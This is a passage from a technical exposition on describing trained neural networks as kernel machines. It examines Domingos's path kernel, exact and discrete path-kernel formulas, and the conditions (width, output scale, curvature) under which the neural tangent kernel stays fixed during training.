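Sui and colleagues propose a formula that needs no added penalty. They move the last layer's weights a small step from their trained values w to w*, then use a first-order approximation of the loss gradient to write w as w* plus a correction with one term per training example. This stays close to the original network. But because w* is close to w, the output ⟨w*, h(x)⟩ makes up nearly all of the prediction, and the formula divides that part equally among the n examples. Only the correction distinguishes the examples, and its terms add up to very little. The formula is not a kernel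 machine by the strict definition, which allows only a constant offset, because ⟨w*, h(x)⟩ varies with the query x.

### Domingos's path kernel

Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, derived a formula that covers all of a network's parameters, not just the last layer's. It uses an idealisation called gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The parameters θ then move continuously, at the rate

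dθ/dt = −Σᵢ ℓ′ᵢ(t) ∇fₜ(xᵢ),

where fₜ is the network at time t. By the chain rule, the output at any query x changes at the rate ⟨∇fₜ(x), dθ/dt⟩. Substituting the first expression into the second gives

dfₜ(x)/dt = −Σᵢ ℓ′ᵢ(t) kₜ(x, xᵢ),

where kₜ is the tangent kernel at time t. At each moment, an example changes the output at x according to how badly the network currently fits the example and how similar the two inputs currently are. Adding up these changes from the start of training to time T gives

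f_T(x) = f₀(x) − Σᵢ ∫ ℓ′ᵢ(t) kₜ(x, xᵢ) dt.

Under gradient flow this is exact for any differentiable model. To turn it into something that looks like a kernel machine, Domingos defines the path kernel P(x, x′) = ∫ kₜ(x, x′) dt and multiplies and divides each term by it:

f_T(x) = f₀(x) + Σᵢ aᵢ(x) P(x, xᵢ), with aᵢ(x) = −∫ ℓ′ᵢ(t) kₜ(x, xᵢ) dt / P(x, xᵢ).

The path kernel is a valid kernel, because a sum or integral of kernels is a kernel. But the weight aᵢ(x) depends on the query x, because it averages the loss derivative over training in proportion to the example's similarity to x at each time. The constant also depends on x, because it is the initial network's output at x. Domingos concedes both points in a remark after the theorem, but argues that the weights still play a role similar to that of the weights in a support vector machine.

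The dependence can be severe. Suppose training has two stages, each lasting one unit of time, and −ℓ′ᵢ for some example is 1 in the first stage and 0.2 in the second.

| Query | Tangent kernel with the example, stage 1 | Stage 2 | Path kernel | Example's contribution | Weight needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Q | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| R | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0.8 | none exists |

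P and Q are equally similar to the example under the path kernel, but the example contributes five times as much to P. For R, the path kernel is 0, so no weight on it can produce the contribution of 0.8. Tangent kernels do change sign. In the network f(x) = u(w₁s + w₂t) from earlier, with u = 1, the kernel between the inputs (1, 1) and (1, −3) is −1 when w = (1, 0) and 7 when w = (3, 0).

The weights do not depend on the query if the tangent kernel keeps its shape throughout training or if the loss derivatives never change. The first condition nearly holds in lazy training, where the parameters hardly move. Domingos also mentions a third option, moving the loss derivative into the kernel and setting every weight to −1. But the resulting function, ∫ ℓ′ᵢ(t) kₜ(x, xᵢ) dt, uses the loss on xᵢ and not the loss on x, so it is not symmetric and therefore not a kernel.

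### Contributions that keep growing

Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, find the weights' dependence on the query x "difficult to interpret" and suggest stopping at the integral formula. They point out that under gradient flow, the network's time derivative is exactly a kernel machine. At any fixed time t, this derivative has weights −ℓ′ᵢ(t), kernel kₜ and constant zero, and the weights don't depend on x.

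The integral formula is clearer, but the size of its terms can mislead. For example, the model f(x) = θ gives every input the same output, and its tangent kernel is always 1. If θ starts at 0 and the model is trained on two examples with labels 0 and 2, with half the squared error as the loss, the output settles at 1. At time 10 the example labelled 0 has contributed −9.5 and the one labelled 2 has contributed 10.5. By time 100 the contributions are −99.5 and 100.5, though the output has barely changed since time 3. Once the output has settled, the two examples' gradients cancel, but each still adds to the total for its own example. Removing either example and retraining would change the output by only 1.

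The training examples' contributions stop growing if the network ends up fitting every example exactly with squared error, because the loss derivatives then go to zero. Domingos shows, however, that a penalty R(θ) on the parameters adds the term −∫ ⟨∇fₜ(x), ∇R⟩ dt to the constant. This term depends on the query and cannot be attributed to any training example. After training settles at a penalised minimum, the term and the examples' contributions can keep growing and cancelling each other. The penalty therefore complicates Domingos's formula, even though it makes the representer point formula possible.

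### Does the formula rule out learned representations?

Domingos argues from the theorem that deep networks, like kernel methods, depend on predefined features, namely the gradients of a predefined function. He writes, "All that gradient descent does is select features from this space". This contradicts the common view that deep networks succeed because, unlike kernel methods, they discover new representations of the data. Guo, He and Morel (2026), in *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, repeat the argument that the architecture fixes a space of features and training selects from it.

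The word "predefined" is misleading because nobody can write down the path kernel before training. A designer fixes the function in advance, but its gradients also depend on the parameters, and the labels affect which parameter values training passes through. The architecture does fix the set of all possible gradient features, but it also fixes the set of all possible hidden layers, and learning a representation usually means finding a good one in that set.

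The theorem could not have settled the matter either, because its proof uses only gradient flow and the chain rule. The identity holds whether a network's hidden layers change completely during training or keep their random starting values. Incudini, Grossi and colleagues (2022), in *The Quantum Path Kernel*, interpret the same formula in the opposite way. They want quantum neural networks, which are largely linear, to benefit from feature learning, and they adopt the path kernel because it accumulates the tangent kernel throughout training and therefore reflects changes in the features. They also write the weights and the constant explicitly as functions of x.

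Courtois and colleagues partly agree with Domingos. They conclude that networks interpolate between known examples, citing networks that learned to fill in outlined shapes but failed on more complicated shapes. Yet in some of their simpler tasks, networks trained by plain gradient descent found a solution that was correct on every possible input. The formula applies equally to those successes and to any failure, so it can't explain the difference. Their failing image network also used a more complex optimiser, for which they had no version of the theorem.

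### Finite steps and practical optimisers

Real training takes steps of finite size. Courtois and colleagues replace the integral with a sum over steps. If ηₛ is the size of step s and kₛ is the tangent kernel at that step, then

f(x) = f₀(x) − Σₛ ηₛ Σᵢ ℓ′ᵢ(s) kₛ(x, xᵢ) + an error of order Σₛ ηₛ²,

apart from a factor of 1/n if the loss is an average. To derive this, they approximate the output's change over each step by its gradient at the start of the step. The error in one step is of the order of the step size squared, and the errors add up. If the step size is constant and the total training time stays the same, halving the step size halves the bound.

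The bound is stated only up to a constant that depends on how much the output curves along the path. For linear regression the output does not curve, and Courtois and colleagues show that the discrete formula is exact. For deep networks, we can't infer much about the error from the sum of squared steps without knowing that constant. In two of their experiments, each with 10,000 steps, the sum is 1 for steps of size 0.01 and 100 for steps of size 0.1. The actual error may be far smaller, because the gradients usually shrink as training converges. The theorem also assumes smooth activation functions, which excludes ReLU.

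Most developers also train on mini-batches, using a random subset of the data at each step. Domingos handles this by dropping the terms for examples outside the current batch. Guo and colleagues prove versions for mini-batch training and for momentum, RMSprop and Adam, three optimisers that modify the steps. Their formulas give the expected output over all random choices of batches, with an error proportional to the learning rate. A user usually has a network from a single run, and its output can differ from that average.

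With momentum, each step partly repeats earlier steps. The formula therefore pairs the query's gradient at time t with a training example's gradient from each earlier time s, with a weight that decays exponentially in t − s. At the common setting β = 0.9, the weight falls by roughly a factor of three every ten steps. The inner product ⟨∇fₜ(x), ∇fₛ(x′)⟩ is not symmetric in x and x′, so it is not a kernel. RMSprop and Adam rescale each parameter's step according to its recent gradients, so the similarity measure includes a rescaling that depends on the whole training set.

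In a later paper, Guo, He and Morel (2026), in *Second-Order Path Kernel Interpolation Formulas in Machine Learning*, work out the main correction for finite steps. For ordinary gradient descent with step size η, they add a second sum over the training examples, with the factor η/2 and with the tangent kernel replaced by

∇f(x)ᵀ H ∇f(x′),

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. The remaining error is of order η². This function is symmetric, but it is positive semi-definite only if H is, and a network's loss is usually not convex. So the correction need not be a kernel. H also depends on every training example at once, which means that one example's term in this sum partly reflects the others. With mini-batches there is a further correction, which combines the curvature of the output with the random variation of the batch gradients.

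### The exact path kernel

The error in the discrete formula comes from treating the query's gradient as constant during a step. Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023), in *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*, remove it by following the query's gradient through the step. Training jumps from θₛ to θₛ₊₁, and we can join the two points with a straight line. The output's total change along the line is the integral of its rate of change, so

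fₛ₊₁(x) − fₛ(x) = −η Σᵢ ℓ′ᵢ(s) ⟨average of ∇f(x) along the line, ∇fₛ(xᵢ)⟩.

The training gradients stay at their values from the start of the step, because those values determined the step. Adding up all the steps gives the final output exactly, however large the steps are. The same argument applies to mini-batches and to other optimisers whose steps are sums of training gradients.

The query contributes an averaged gradient and the training example a gradient from a single point, so exchanging them would change the result. Bell and colleagues restore symmetry by making two copies of the input space, one for training points and one for test points. The feature vector of an input is its gradient at the start of the step in the training copy, and its gradient at a point that moves along the line in the test copy. The inner product of these features, averaged over the line, is symmetric and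 positive semi-definite on the two copies together. As a result, a photograph in the training set has different features as a training example and as a query, and Bell and colleagues note that the representation need not be continuous.

The sum over steps accounts only for the change since the start of training, so the formula also includes a constant, the initial output f₀(x). In a randomly initialised network, this constant differs between queries. Bell and colleagues set all the last layer's weights to zero at the start, so that every class has the same probability for every input. With ten classes, each log-probability then starts at −log 10, or about −2.3. This does not help with a network fine-tuned from an existing model, because f₀(x) is then the existing model's prediction and the sum explains only what fine-tuning changed.

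Evaluating the formula takes a lot of computation. Bell and colleagues saved the parameters of a small image classifier at every training step and approximated each average with 200 points along the line. With a single point, which is equivalent to the discrete formula, the match with the network's predictions was visibly poor. Because the formula is an identity, close agreement confirms that the code and the averages are accurate but is not evidence about how the network works. Representer points take much less computation, and Yeh and colleagues computed them for a large image classifier in under a minute.

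An exact sum also does not determine how much each example contributed. Bell and colleagues mention that the straight line is an arbitrary choice, and that the parameters could instead change one at a time. Consider the model f(x) = x₁u + x₂w + x₃uw with parameters u = w = 1. In one step, training example A = (1, 0, 0) raises u to 2 and training example B = (0, 1, 0) raises w to 2. The output at the query (0, 0, 1) is uw, which rises from 1 to 4. This increase of 3 can be divided exactly between A and B in several ways. Along the straight line, each contributes 1.5. If u changes first, A contributes 1 and B contributes 2. If w changes first, A contributes 2 and B contributes 1.

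### Merging the steps into one kernel machine

The exact formula is a sum of kernel machines, one per training step, each with its own weights −ηℓ′ᵢ(s). To merge them into a single kernel machine, Bell and colleagues require every example's loss derivative to stay constant during training. The sum over steps can then go into the kernel. They show that cross-entropy satisfies this condition if the network's output is defined as the log-softmax, the logarithm of each class's probability. The loss is then minus the output for the correct class, so its derivative is −1 for that class and 0 for the others at every step.

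The training signal from an example weakens as the network learns to classify it, and the weakening appears in the output's gradient. The table gives the same loss, −log p, for three choices of output in a two-class network, where p is the probability of the correct class and z is its logit.

| What counts as the output | Loss derivative | Gradient that enters the kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Probability p | −1/p | ∇p = p(1 − p)∇z |
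| Log-probability log p | −1 | ∇log p = (1 − p)∇z |
| Logit z | −(1 − p) | ∇z |

The product of the last two columns is −(1 − p)∇z in every row, so the three choices describe the same training steps. The factor 1 − p is the prediction error. If the output is the logit, the error is in the weight, which changes during training. If the output is the log-probability, the weight is constant and the error is in the gradient, and therefore in the kernel. In that case, when an example's probability rises from 0.5 to 0.99, the factor 1 − p in its feature vector shrinks to a fiftieth of its earlier value.

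The merger is mathematically sound, but it works by putting the training history into the kernel. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that it fails for squared error, and also if the log-softmax counts as part of the loss. Whether a classifier is "exactly a kernel machine" therefore depends on whether we assign the log-softmax to the network or to the loss, a choice that doesn't affect the trained parameters or any prediction. They also criticise an earlier construction by Chen and co-authors, which loses symmetry because it puts the size of the loss derivative into the kernel for only one of the two inputs. Bell and colleagues instead put an error factor into the features of both inputs.

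With more than two classes, an example labelled "cat" also affects the log-probability of "dog", so a single similarity score for two inputs is not enough. Bell and colleagues use a matrix of scores, which is equivalent to defining the kernel on pairs of an input and a class. In the limit of small steps, the kernel compares ∇log p for the query and the class of interest with ∇log p for the training example and its label. These are loss gradients with the sign reversed, so this is the loss path kernel, which *Generalization Bound of Gradient Flow through Training Trajectory and Data-dependent Kernel* (2025) uses to study how well networks do on new data. In this form, the log-probability of any class is its starting value plus a sum in which all the training examples have exactly the same weight. The examples' contributions therefore differ only through the kernel, which itself depends on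 the training set.

### A kernel that fits every function

How much does it mean, then, that a network satisfies the definition of a kernel machine? Take any function f, whether a trained network or a table of random numbers, and define

k(x, x′) = f(x)f(x′).

This is symmetric, and it is positive semi-definite because Σᵢⱼ cᵢcⱼf(xᵢ)f(xⱼ) = (Σᵢ cᵢf(xᵢ))², which is never negative. Now pick any training input x₁ at which f is not zero. Then

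f(x) = (1/f(x₁)) · k(x, x₁).

So f is a kernel machine with a single term, a weight that does not depend on the query, and a constant of zero. The formula is exact but useless as an explanation, because it attributes every prediction to x₁ when any other input with a non-zero output would work equally well.

Writing f as a kernel machine therefore explains nothing unless something other than f constrains the kernel. The classical Representer Theorem does this by fixing the kernel before the data arrive. In *Sample based Explanations via Generalized Representers*, Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2023) prove that the only explanations satisfying a set of natural axioms are those that multiply a query-independent importance for each training example by a kernel. The axioms exclude Domingos's query-dependent weights but leave the choice of kernel open, so they still allow the form of the one-term explanation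 above.

Using separate copies of the input space for training and test points loosens the definition further. Take any contributions g(x, xᵢ) that add up to the output. If the training copy of xᵢ has a feature vector with 1 in position i and 0 elsewhere, and the test copy of x has the feature vector (g(x, x₁), …, g(x, xₙ)), then their inner product is g(x, xᵢ). So g is part of a valid kernel, and every weight is 1. This turns the exact formula for squared error into a single kernel machine, even though Bell and colleagues could not merge its steps. Their own kernel is more meaningful than this one because its features are gradients from the actual training run, not because it is symmetric and positive semi-definite.

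Path kernels avoid the worst of the problem because the architecture, the starting parameters and the training run determine the kernel, so the analyst can't choose it after seeing which explanation would look good. Each term also has a meaning. For a small step, −ηℓ′ᵢ(s)kₛ(x, xᵢ) is approximately how much including example i in that step changed the output at x. The one-term kernel provides no such information. The term does not measure the effect of leaving the example out of the whole run, because the later parameters, and with them the later kernels and loss derivatives, would have been different.

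The escape is incomplete in another way too. The gradient of a network's output with respect to its last layer's weights is h(x), so the tangent kernel includes the term ⟨h(x), h(x′)⟩. Courtois and colleagues observe that the network itself is therefore a linear function of its own tangent features. We can take this a step further by splitting h(x) into a part along w and a part orthogonal to it. The part along w has length |f(x)|/‖w‖, which gives

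⟨h(x), h(x′)⟩ = f(x)f(x′)/‖w‖² + an inner product of the orthogonal parts.

The one-term kernel is a component of both the tangent kernel and the kernel used for representer points. How much this matters depends on the component's size relative to the rest of each kernel. In a classifier that gives all images of a class nearly the same last-layer features, similarity to a training image carries little information beyond the predicted class. Sui and colleagues found that representer points gave nearly identical rankings of training images for different test images with the same predicted class.

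A kernel from the end of training, or from the whole training path, depends on the labels it is supposed to help explain. We can compute the tangent kernel at the start of training without the labels, but a formula that uses only this initial kernel gives the right output only if the kernel changes little during training.

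## Theory of when the tangent kernel stays fixed during training

The exact formulas for a trained network require its whole training history because the tangent kernel changes during training. If the kernel stayed constant, training would be linear regression on features fixed at the start, and most of the classical guarantees would apply again. Mathematicians have proved that very wide networks can train this way. The proofs depend on how the network is scaled, where its narrowest layer is and which loss it minimises. Networks learn some tasks only because their kernel changes.

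### What a constant kernel restores

Suppose we replace a network by its first-order approximation around the initial parameters θ₀:

f(x) ≈ f₀(x) + ⟨∇f₀(x), θ − θ₀⟩.

This linearised model is linear in the parameters, though usually not in the input x. Its features are the gradients at initialisation, so its tangent kernel never changes. Conversely, a model with a constant tangent kernel must be linear in its parameters, as Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020) point out in *On the linearity of large non-linear models*.

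With half the squared error as the loss, the list of training errors e = y − f follows de/dt = −Ke under gradient flow, where K is the kernel matrix. If K is constant, the solution is e(t) = exp(−Kt)e(0), and each prediction follows from it. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, give the formula, which for a learning rate of 1 is

f_t(x) = f₀(x) + k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ (I − exp(−Kt)) (y − f₀).

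Here k(x) is the vector of kernel values between x and the training inputs, and the f₀ in the last bracket is the vector of initial outputs on those inputs. Everything after k(x)ᵀ is a vector of n weights that, unlike Domingos's, do not depend on the query. So at any point in training, including an early stop, the model is its initial output plus a kernel machine.

If training continues until the errors vanish, the weights become a = K⁻¹(y − f₀). Of all the parameter settings that fit the data exactly, this one is closest to θ₀. The classical theorem covers this case, with a penalty that measures distance from a starting function. Deletion also has a closed form again. Letting λ go to zero in the ridge formula gives

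error at xᵢ after deleting i = aᵢ / (K⁻¹)ᵢᵢ,

provided the retrained model starts from the same initial parameters. A different random start changes f₀ and with it the prediction, even if the kernel is the same.

The model learns the pattern in each eigenvector of K at a rate set by its eigenvalue μ. After time t it has learned a fraction 1 − exp(−μt) of the pattern, so stopping early suppresses the slow patterns much as a ridge penalty does. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) found that the three largest eigenvalues for 512 handwritten digits were 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. The first pattern is almost a constant function, and the second takes about 42 times as long to learn.

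### The infinite-width result

Jacot and colleagues proved that real networks approach this behaviour as they get wider. Their networks are fully connected, with smooth activation functions and independent standard Gaussian initial weights. Each layer divides its weighted sums by the square root of the number of neurons that feed into it. As the hidden layers grow, one after another, the initial tangent kernel converges to a limit that is no longer random. It follows from a recursion over layers,

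Θ_{L+1}(x, x′) = Θ_L(x, x′) · Σ̇_{L+1}(x, x′) + Σ_{L+1}(x, x′),

where Σ is the average product of a neuron's activations on the two inputs, plus a constant for the bias, and Σ̇ is the average product of the slopes of its activation function. The last term comes from training the last layer and the first from training all the earlier ones. The labels appear nowhere in it.

Their second theorem is that the kernel stays at this limit over any fixed length of training time, as long as the total error signal over that time remains bounded. Squared error meets this condition.

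A network with one hidden layer of m neurons shows why. Its output is

f(x) = (1/√m) Σᵢ vᵢσ(⟨wᵢ, x⟩).

The factor 1/√m makes each neuron's gradient small, so training moves each neuron's weights by only about 1/√m. The output still changes by a constant amount, because m neurons each contribute a change of about 1/√m × 1/√m = 1/m. The tangent kernel, however, is an average over neurons, so if every term changes by about 1/√m, the kernel changes by at most about 1/√m.

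Lee and colleagues extended the result to ordinary gradient descent and to all times. If the loss is squared error, the limiting kernel matrix has no zero eigenvalues and the learning rate is small enough, the output of a network of width m stays within order 1/√m of the linearised model's output throughout training, so making the network 100 times wider cuts the bound by a factor of ten. In their experiments the kernel changed by closer to 1/m, which is less than the theorem's bound. The gap between a network's own initial kernel and the infinite-width formula shrinks only as 1/√m, so to explain a particular network it is better to compute the kernel from that network.

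### Laziness and output scale

Scaling up a model's output can also keep its tangent kernel nearly constant, even if the model is not wide. In *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) showed that this works for almost any differentiable model, however few parameters it has, and called it lazy training. If a model's initial output is zero and its output is multiplied by a large number α, the parameters need to move only about 1/α as far to change the output by 1. The model is nearly linear over such a short distance. Over a fixed training time, its outputs differ from those of the linearised model by at most order 1/α.

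For squared error, they measure how lazy a model is by

κ = (initial error) × (size of the second derivative) / (size of the gradient)²,

with the derivatives taken with respect to the parameters. The ratio compares how fast the gradients change with how fast the loss falls. When κ is far below 1, the model can fit the data before its gradients have changed much. A large κ does not prove the opposite, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

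The model f(x) = abx has two parameters, and its tangent kernel is (a² + b²)xx′. When it is trained on the single example x = 1, y = 1, it has to learn a slope of 1. The second derivative has size 1 and the squared gradient is a² + b², so κ = |ab − 1|/(a² + b²). Gradient flow gives da/dt = (1 − ab)b and db/dt = (1 − ab)a, so a² − b² never changes. Together with the final condition ab = 1, this determines where training ends.

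| Start | κ | a² + b² at the start | a² + b² at the end | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = b = 0.1 | 49.5 | 0.02 | 2 | hundredfold |
| a = 10, b = 0 | 0.01 | 100 | 100.02 | 0.02% |

From the small start, a and b stay equal and both end at 1. From the large start, training ends with (a² + b²)² = (a² − b²)² + 4(ab)² = 10,004. Both cases have the same architecture, data and final function.

In this model the kernel changes only in size, which speeds up training but does not affect the result. With two inputs, its shape can change too. Let f(s, t) = a₁b₁s + a₂b₂t, whose tangent kernel is (a₁² + b₁²)ss′ + (a₂² + b₂²)tt′. Training starts from a₁ = a₂ = α and b₁ = b₂ = 0 and uses one example, with input (2, 1) and label 2, the same example used earlier to distinguish a squared penalty from a sum of absolute values. Gradient flow again has an exact solution.

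| Start | Final slopes for s and t | Kernel coefficients, start | Kernel coefficients, end |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 10 | 0.80 and 0.40 | 100 and 100 | 100.01 and 100.00 |
| α = 0.1 | 0.975 and 0.049 | 0.01 and 0.01 | 1.95 and 0.10 |

The lazy model's solution is a multiple of the training input, (2, 1), as the Representer Theorem requires. The other model ends up close to (1, 0), the solution with the smallest sum of absolute values. No kernel machine with the initial kernel could match it, because with one training example such a machine can only produce multiples of that example's input. Refitting with the final kernel gives slopes of 0.987 and 0.025, which is closer, but for the query (0, 1) the trained network's output is still about twice what the final kernel predicts.

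Chizat and colleagues doubted that lazy training explains the success of deep learning. They trained widened image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, both normally and in the lazy regime, with α = 10⁷. A VGG-11 network reached 89.7% test accuracy when trained normally and 61.7% when lazy, and a ResNet reached 91.0% and 56.7%. Methods with fixed, hand-designed or random features had reached 82% to 84%. But the lazy networks also had only 61% and 55% accuracy on their training data. Their kernel matrices had some very small eigenvalues, so many patterns were still unlearned when training stopped. Part of the gap is therefore due to slow optimisation, not the limits of a fixed kernel.

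### Curvature, and architectures where the kernel moves at any width

In a network of width m, each parameter moves only about 1/√m during training, but there are so many parameters that the total Euclidean distance they move does not shrink as the network widens. It cannot shrink, because the output has to change by a fixed amount and the gradient is bounded. Liu and colleagues therefore object to a common explanation of the infinite-width result, that wide networks have a constant kernel because their parameters barely move.

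The network's curvature with respect to its weights shrinks as its width m grows. For a network with one hidden layer, a single input number x and fixed output weights vᵢ, the matrix of second derivatives is diagonal, with entries vᵢσ″(wᵢx)x²/√m. Its norm is the largest absolute value of these entries, which is of order 1/√m. The squared length of the gradient is a sum of m terms of order 1/m, so it does not shrink. Liu and colleagues prove that if the norm of the second-derivative matrix is below ε everywhere within distance R of the initial weights, the kernel changes by at most order εR there. For deep networks with a linear output layer, including convolutional and residual ones, the norm falls as 1/√m up to logarithmic factors, where m is now the width of the narrowest hidden layer.

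Multiplying the output by α makes κ small because the required change is then small compared with the model's scale. Greater width doesn't affect the required change, but makes κ small by reducing the curvature relative to the gradient.

The curvature does not vanish if the output passes through a nonlinear function φ. The gradient of φ(f(x)) is φ′(f(x))∇f(x), so the new kernel is

φ′(f(x)) φ′(f(x′)) k(x, x′).

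Training has to change f, and the two slope factors change with it, however wide the network is. Suppose a two-class network's probability for a training example rises from 0.5 to 0.9. The slope of the sigmoid function, p(1 − p), falls from 0.25 to 0.09. The probability's kernel between that example and itself contains this slope squared, so it falls to about an eighth of its initial value. During the same run, the kernel for the logit can stay almost constant. Liu and colleagues saw this in networks with up to a million hidden neurons. Whether the kernel stays fixed therefore depends on what we count as the output, as with the log-softmax in Bell and colleagues' formula. A fixed-kernel explanation should decompose the logits and apply the softmax afterwards.

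A narrow layer is a more serious obstacle, because a single one can make a network fail the condition even if the network has billions of parameters. Liu and colleagues prove that if a network has a one-neuron layer between two wide ones, the curvature stays above a positive constant however wide those two are. In an experiment with wide layers of 10,000 neurons, they widened the middle layer from 3 neurons to 1,000, and the kernel's change fell roughly as one over the square root of the middle layer's width.

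Liu and colleagues also prove that wide networks with certain nonlinear outputs reach zero training error exponentially fast while their kernel changes substantially, so successful training is not evidence of a constant kernel. Fast convergence requires only that the kernel's smallest eigenvalue stays away from zero.

### Depth and long training with cross-entropy

The infinite-width theorems hold the depth fixed while the width grows. In Liu and colleagues' bound on the curvature, the constant grows at least as the cube of the number of layers, and exponentially if the layers can amplify differences in their inputs. That is only an upper bound, but *Finite Depth and Width Corrections to the Neural Tangent Kernel* (Hanin and Nica, 2019) shows that in ReLU networks with random initial weights, the kernel's random variation and its change in the first training step both grow exponentially with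 the ratio of depth to width. If depth and width go to infinity together at a fixed ratio, the kernel remains random and still changes during training. At a width of 1,000, the kernel of a 300-layer ReLU network should therefore vary and change more than that of a 3-layer one.

Pleiss and Cunningham, in *The Limitations of Large Width in Neural Networks*, found a similar opposition in Bayesian networks, which average over many parameter settings instead of training one. In a two-layer network, the average prediction is a mixture of weighted sums over the training examples, each with its own kernel, and the labels affect which kernels get the most weight. As the width grows, these kernels converge to a single kernel that doesn't depend on the labels. Greater width makes the distribution of random networks more Gaussian, while greater depth makes it less Gaussian. For both Bayesian networks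 and ordinary ones trained with a penalty on squared weights, test accuracy peaked at a moderate width, at most 16 hidden units on small datasets and around 500 on CIFAR-10.

Cross-entropy causes a different problem. With ordinary labels it has no minimum, because the loss keeps falling as the logit of the correct class grows. For one example with a kernel value of 1, gradient flow gives dz/dt = 1/(1 + exp(z)) for the logit z. Starting from 0, z reaches about 4.6 at time 100 and 9.2 at time 10,000. The logit grows slowly but without limit, so the parameters eventually leave any region in which the network is nearly linear. Lee and colleagues found that the linearised model's error became much worse late in training with this loss.

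Plenk, Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues (2026), in *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification*, prove that the problem is solved by either label smoothing or a penalty (β/2)‖θ − θ₀‖² on the distance the parameters have moved. Label smoothing gives every class a positive target probability. With targets of 0.9 and 0.1, the best logit is log 9, or about 2.2, and training can settle there. With either change, the logits of a network of width m stay within order 1/√m of the linearised model's throughout training, up to logarithmic factors. For label smoothing with a standard softmax, this holds after subtracting the average logit, which does not affect the probabilities.

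With the penalty, the linearised model ends at

f(x) = f₀(x) + (1/β) Σᵢ k(x, xᵢ)(pᵢ − qᵢ),

where pᵢ is the list of target probabilities for example i and qᵢ the list of fitted ones. This closely resembles the representer point formula, in which an example's weight is also its remaining error divided by the penalty. The difference is that k now covers all the layers and does not depend on the labels, so the sum includes the effect of each example on the early layers too. Ordinary weight decay pulls parameters towards zero instead of towards their starting values, and the theorem does not cover it.

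### How wide is wide enough?

A user with one finite network needs a numerical error bound. *Quantitative convergence of trained single layer neural networks to Gaussian processes* (2025) provides such bounds for networks with one hidden layer and describes explicit finite-width results as scarce. *Minimax-Optimal Generalization Bounds for Smooth Deep Neural Networks* (2026) bounds the difference between a deep network and its kernel counterpart under gradient descent. For a fixed training time, this bound shrinks as the network gets wider, but longer training requires a wider network to keep the bound small.

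*Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory* (Zhu, 2026) gives a machine-checked proof in Lean that training converges and the kernel stays close to its starting value. The theorem applies to networks with one hidden layer, a smooth bounded activation function and fixed biases, trained with squared error. It also requires the neurons to be initialised in pairs that cancel, so that f₀ is zero.

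The proof is difficult because its conditions are circular. The kernel is stable if the parameters stay close to their initial values, and the parameters stay close if the errors shrink quickly, but the errors shrink quickly only if the kernel is stable. To get around this, we suppose that the kernel does drift too far and consider the first time it does. Until then the kernel was stable, so the errors shrank exponentially and the parameters moved only a short distance. If the network is wide enough, that distance is too small to cause the drift, which is a contradiction, so the kernel never drifts too far.

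For the tanh activation function, 16 training examples and a 1% chance of failure, Zhu calculates that the theorem requires a width between 2.5 × 10¹⁵ and 5.4 × 10¹⁵ neurons. With typical labels, the required width grows as the fourth power of the number of examples divided by the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix. These widths are sufficient, but there is no proof that they are necessary. Lee and colleagues observed close agreement between a network and its linearised version with layers of 2,048 neurons and 256 training images. The theorem explains why such agreement is possible but does not guarantee it for a network of practical size.

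Even a tight bound on the linearised model's output error can be too weak to guarantee accurate attributions. If the model is within ε of the network both before and after we delete an example, it predicts the effect of the deletion to within 2ε. Deleting one example among thousands can easily change the output by less than that. The linearised model can therefore match the network's outputs to two decimal places and still get the sign of a deletion effect wrong.

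### Can a network with a fixed kernel learn features?

Jacot and colleagues noted that the change in each hidden neuron's activation during training shrinks to zero as the network gets wider. This is odd because people usually assume that hidden layers learn useful representations. They added that the neurons' many tiny changes still have a significant effect together. AI alignment researchers have since debated the implications online.

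One side held that networks in this limit cannot learn features. If no hidden neuron changes its function, a neuron that detects cars would have to exist before training, which is very unlikely. It would also be hard to explain transfer learning, in which developers train a network on one task and then adapt it to another with little data. With a fixed kernel, training on the first task changes only the starting function for the second. If the first task leaves the network computing f₁, training on the second gives

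f(x) = f₁(x) + k(x)ᵀK⁻¹(y − f₁),

so the first task helps only if f₁ happens to be close to the new target at new inputs. Reversing the sign of the new labels could turn the help into harm, even though the relevant features would be the same.

The other side accepted the mathematics but questioned the interpretation. Interpretability researchers often find features in combinations of neurons, and a combination can change even if each neuron barely does. Randomly initialised networks also contain subnetworks that already perform well, so useful detectors may be more common at the start than intuition suggests. Kernel models had matched networks on several tasks, so this side found it implausible that they missed something essential. It wanted experiments on the internals of such networks as well as proofs.

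In a layer of m neurons, training changes each activation by about 1/√m, so the vector of changes has a norm of order 1. A linear combination of neurons that aligns with these changes can therefore change by a constant amount, and the network's output is one such combination. But the full activation vector has a norm of order √m, so the inner products between different inputs' activations, divided by m, stay fixed as m goes to infinity. The largest principal components, where analysts usually look for features, stay fixed too. The second side is therefore right that some combinations change, but these changes don't affect which inputs have similar activations, and the features available for the next task are still those of the random initial network.

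Whether trained networks of realistic size resemble this limit is an empirical question. As the first side pointed out, kernels had done well mostly on simple tasks that other methods could already solve.

### Infinite networks that learn features

The tangent kernel stays constant because of the factor 1/√m, not because of infinite width alone. If the factor is 1/m instead, so that the output is an average over neurons, and the learning rate is multiplied by m to compensate, each neuron's weights move by an amount that does not depend on m. The tangent kernel is still an average over neurons, but every term in it now also changes by an amount that does not depend on m, so the kernel changes too. Theorists call this the mean-field limit. Chizat and colleagues compared the two factors on data generated by a network with three hidden neurons and 100 inputs. With 1/√m, wider networks did worse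 on new data, whereas with 1/m the test error stayed close to zero.

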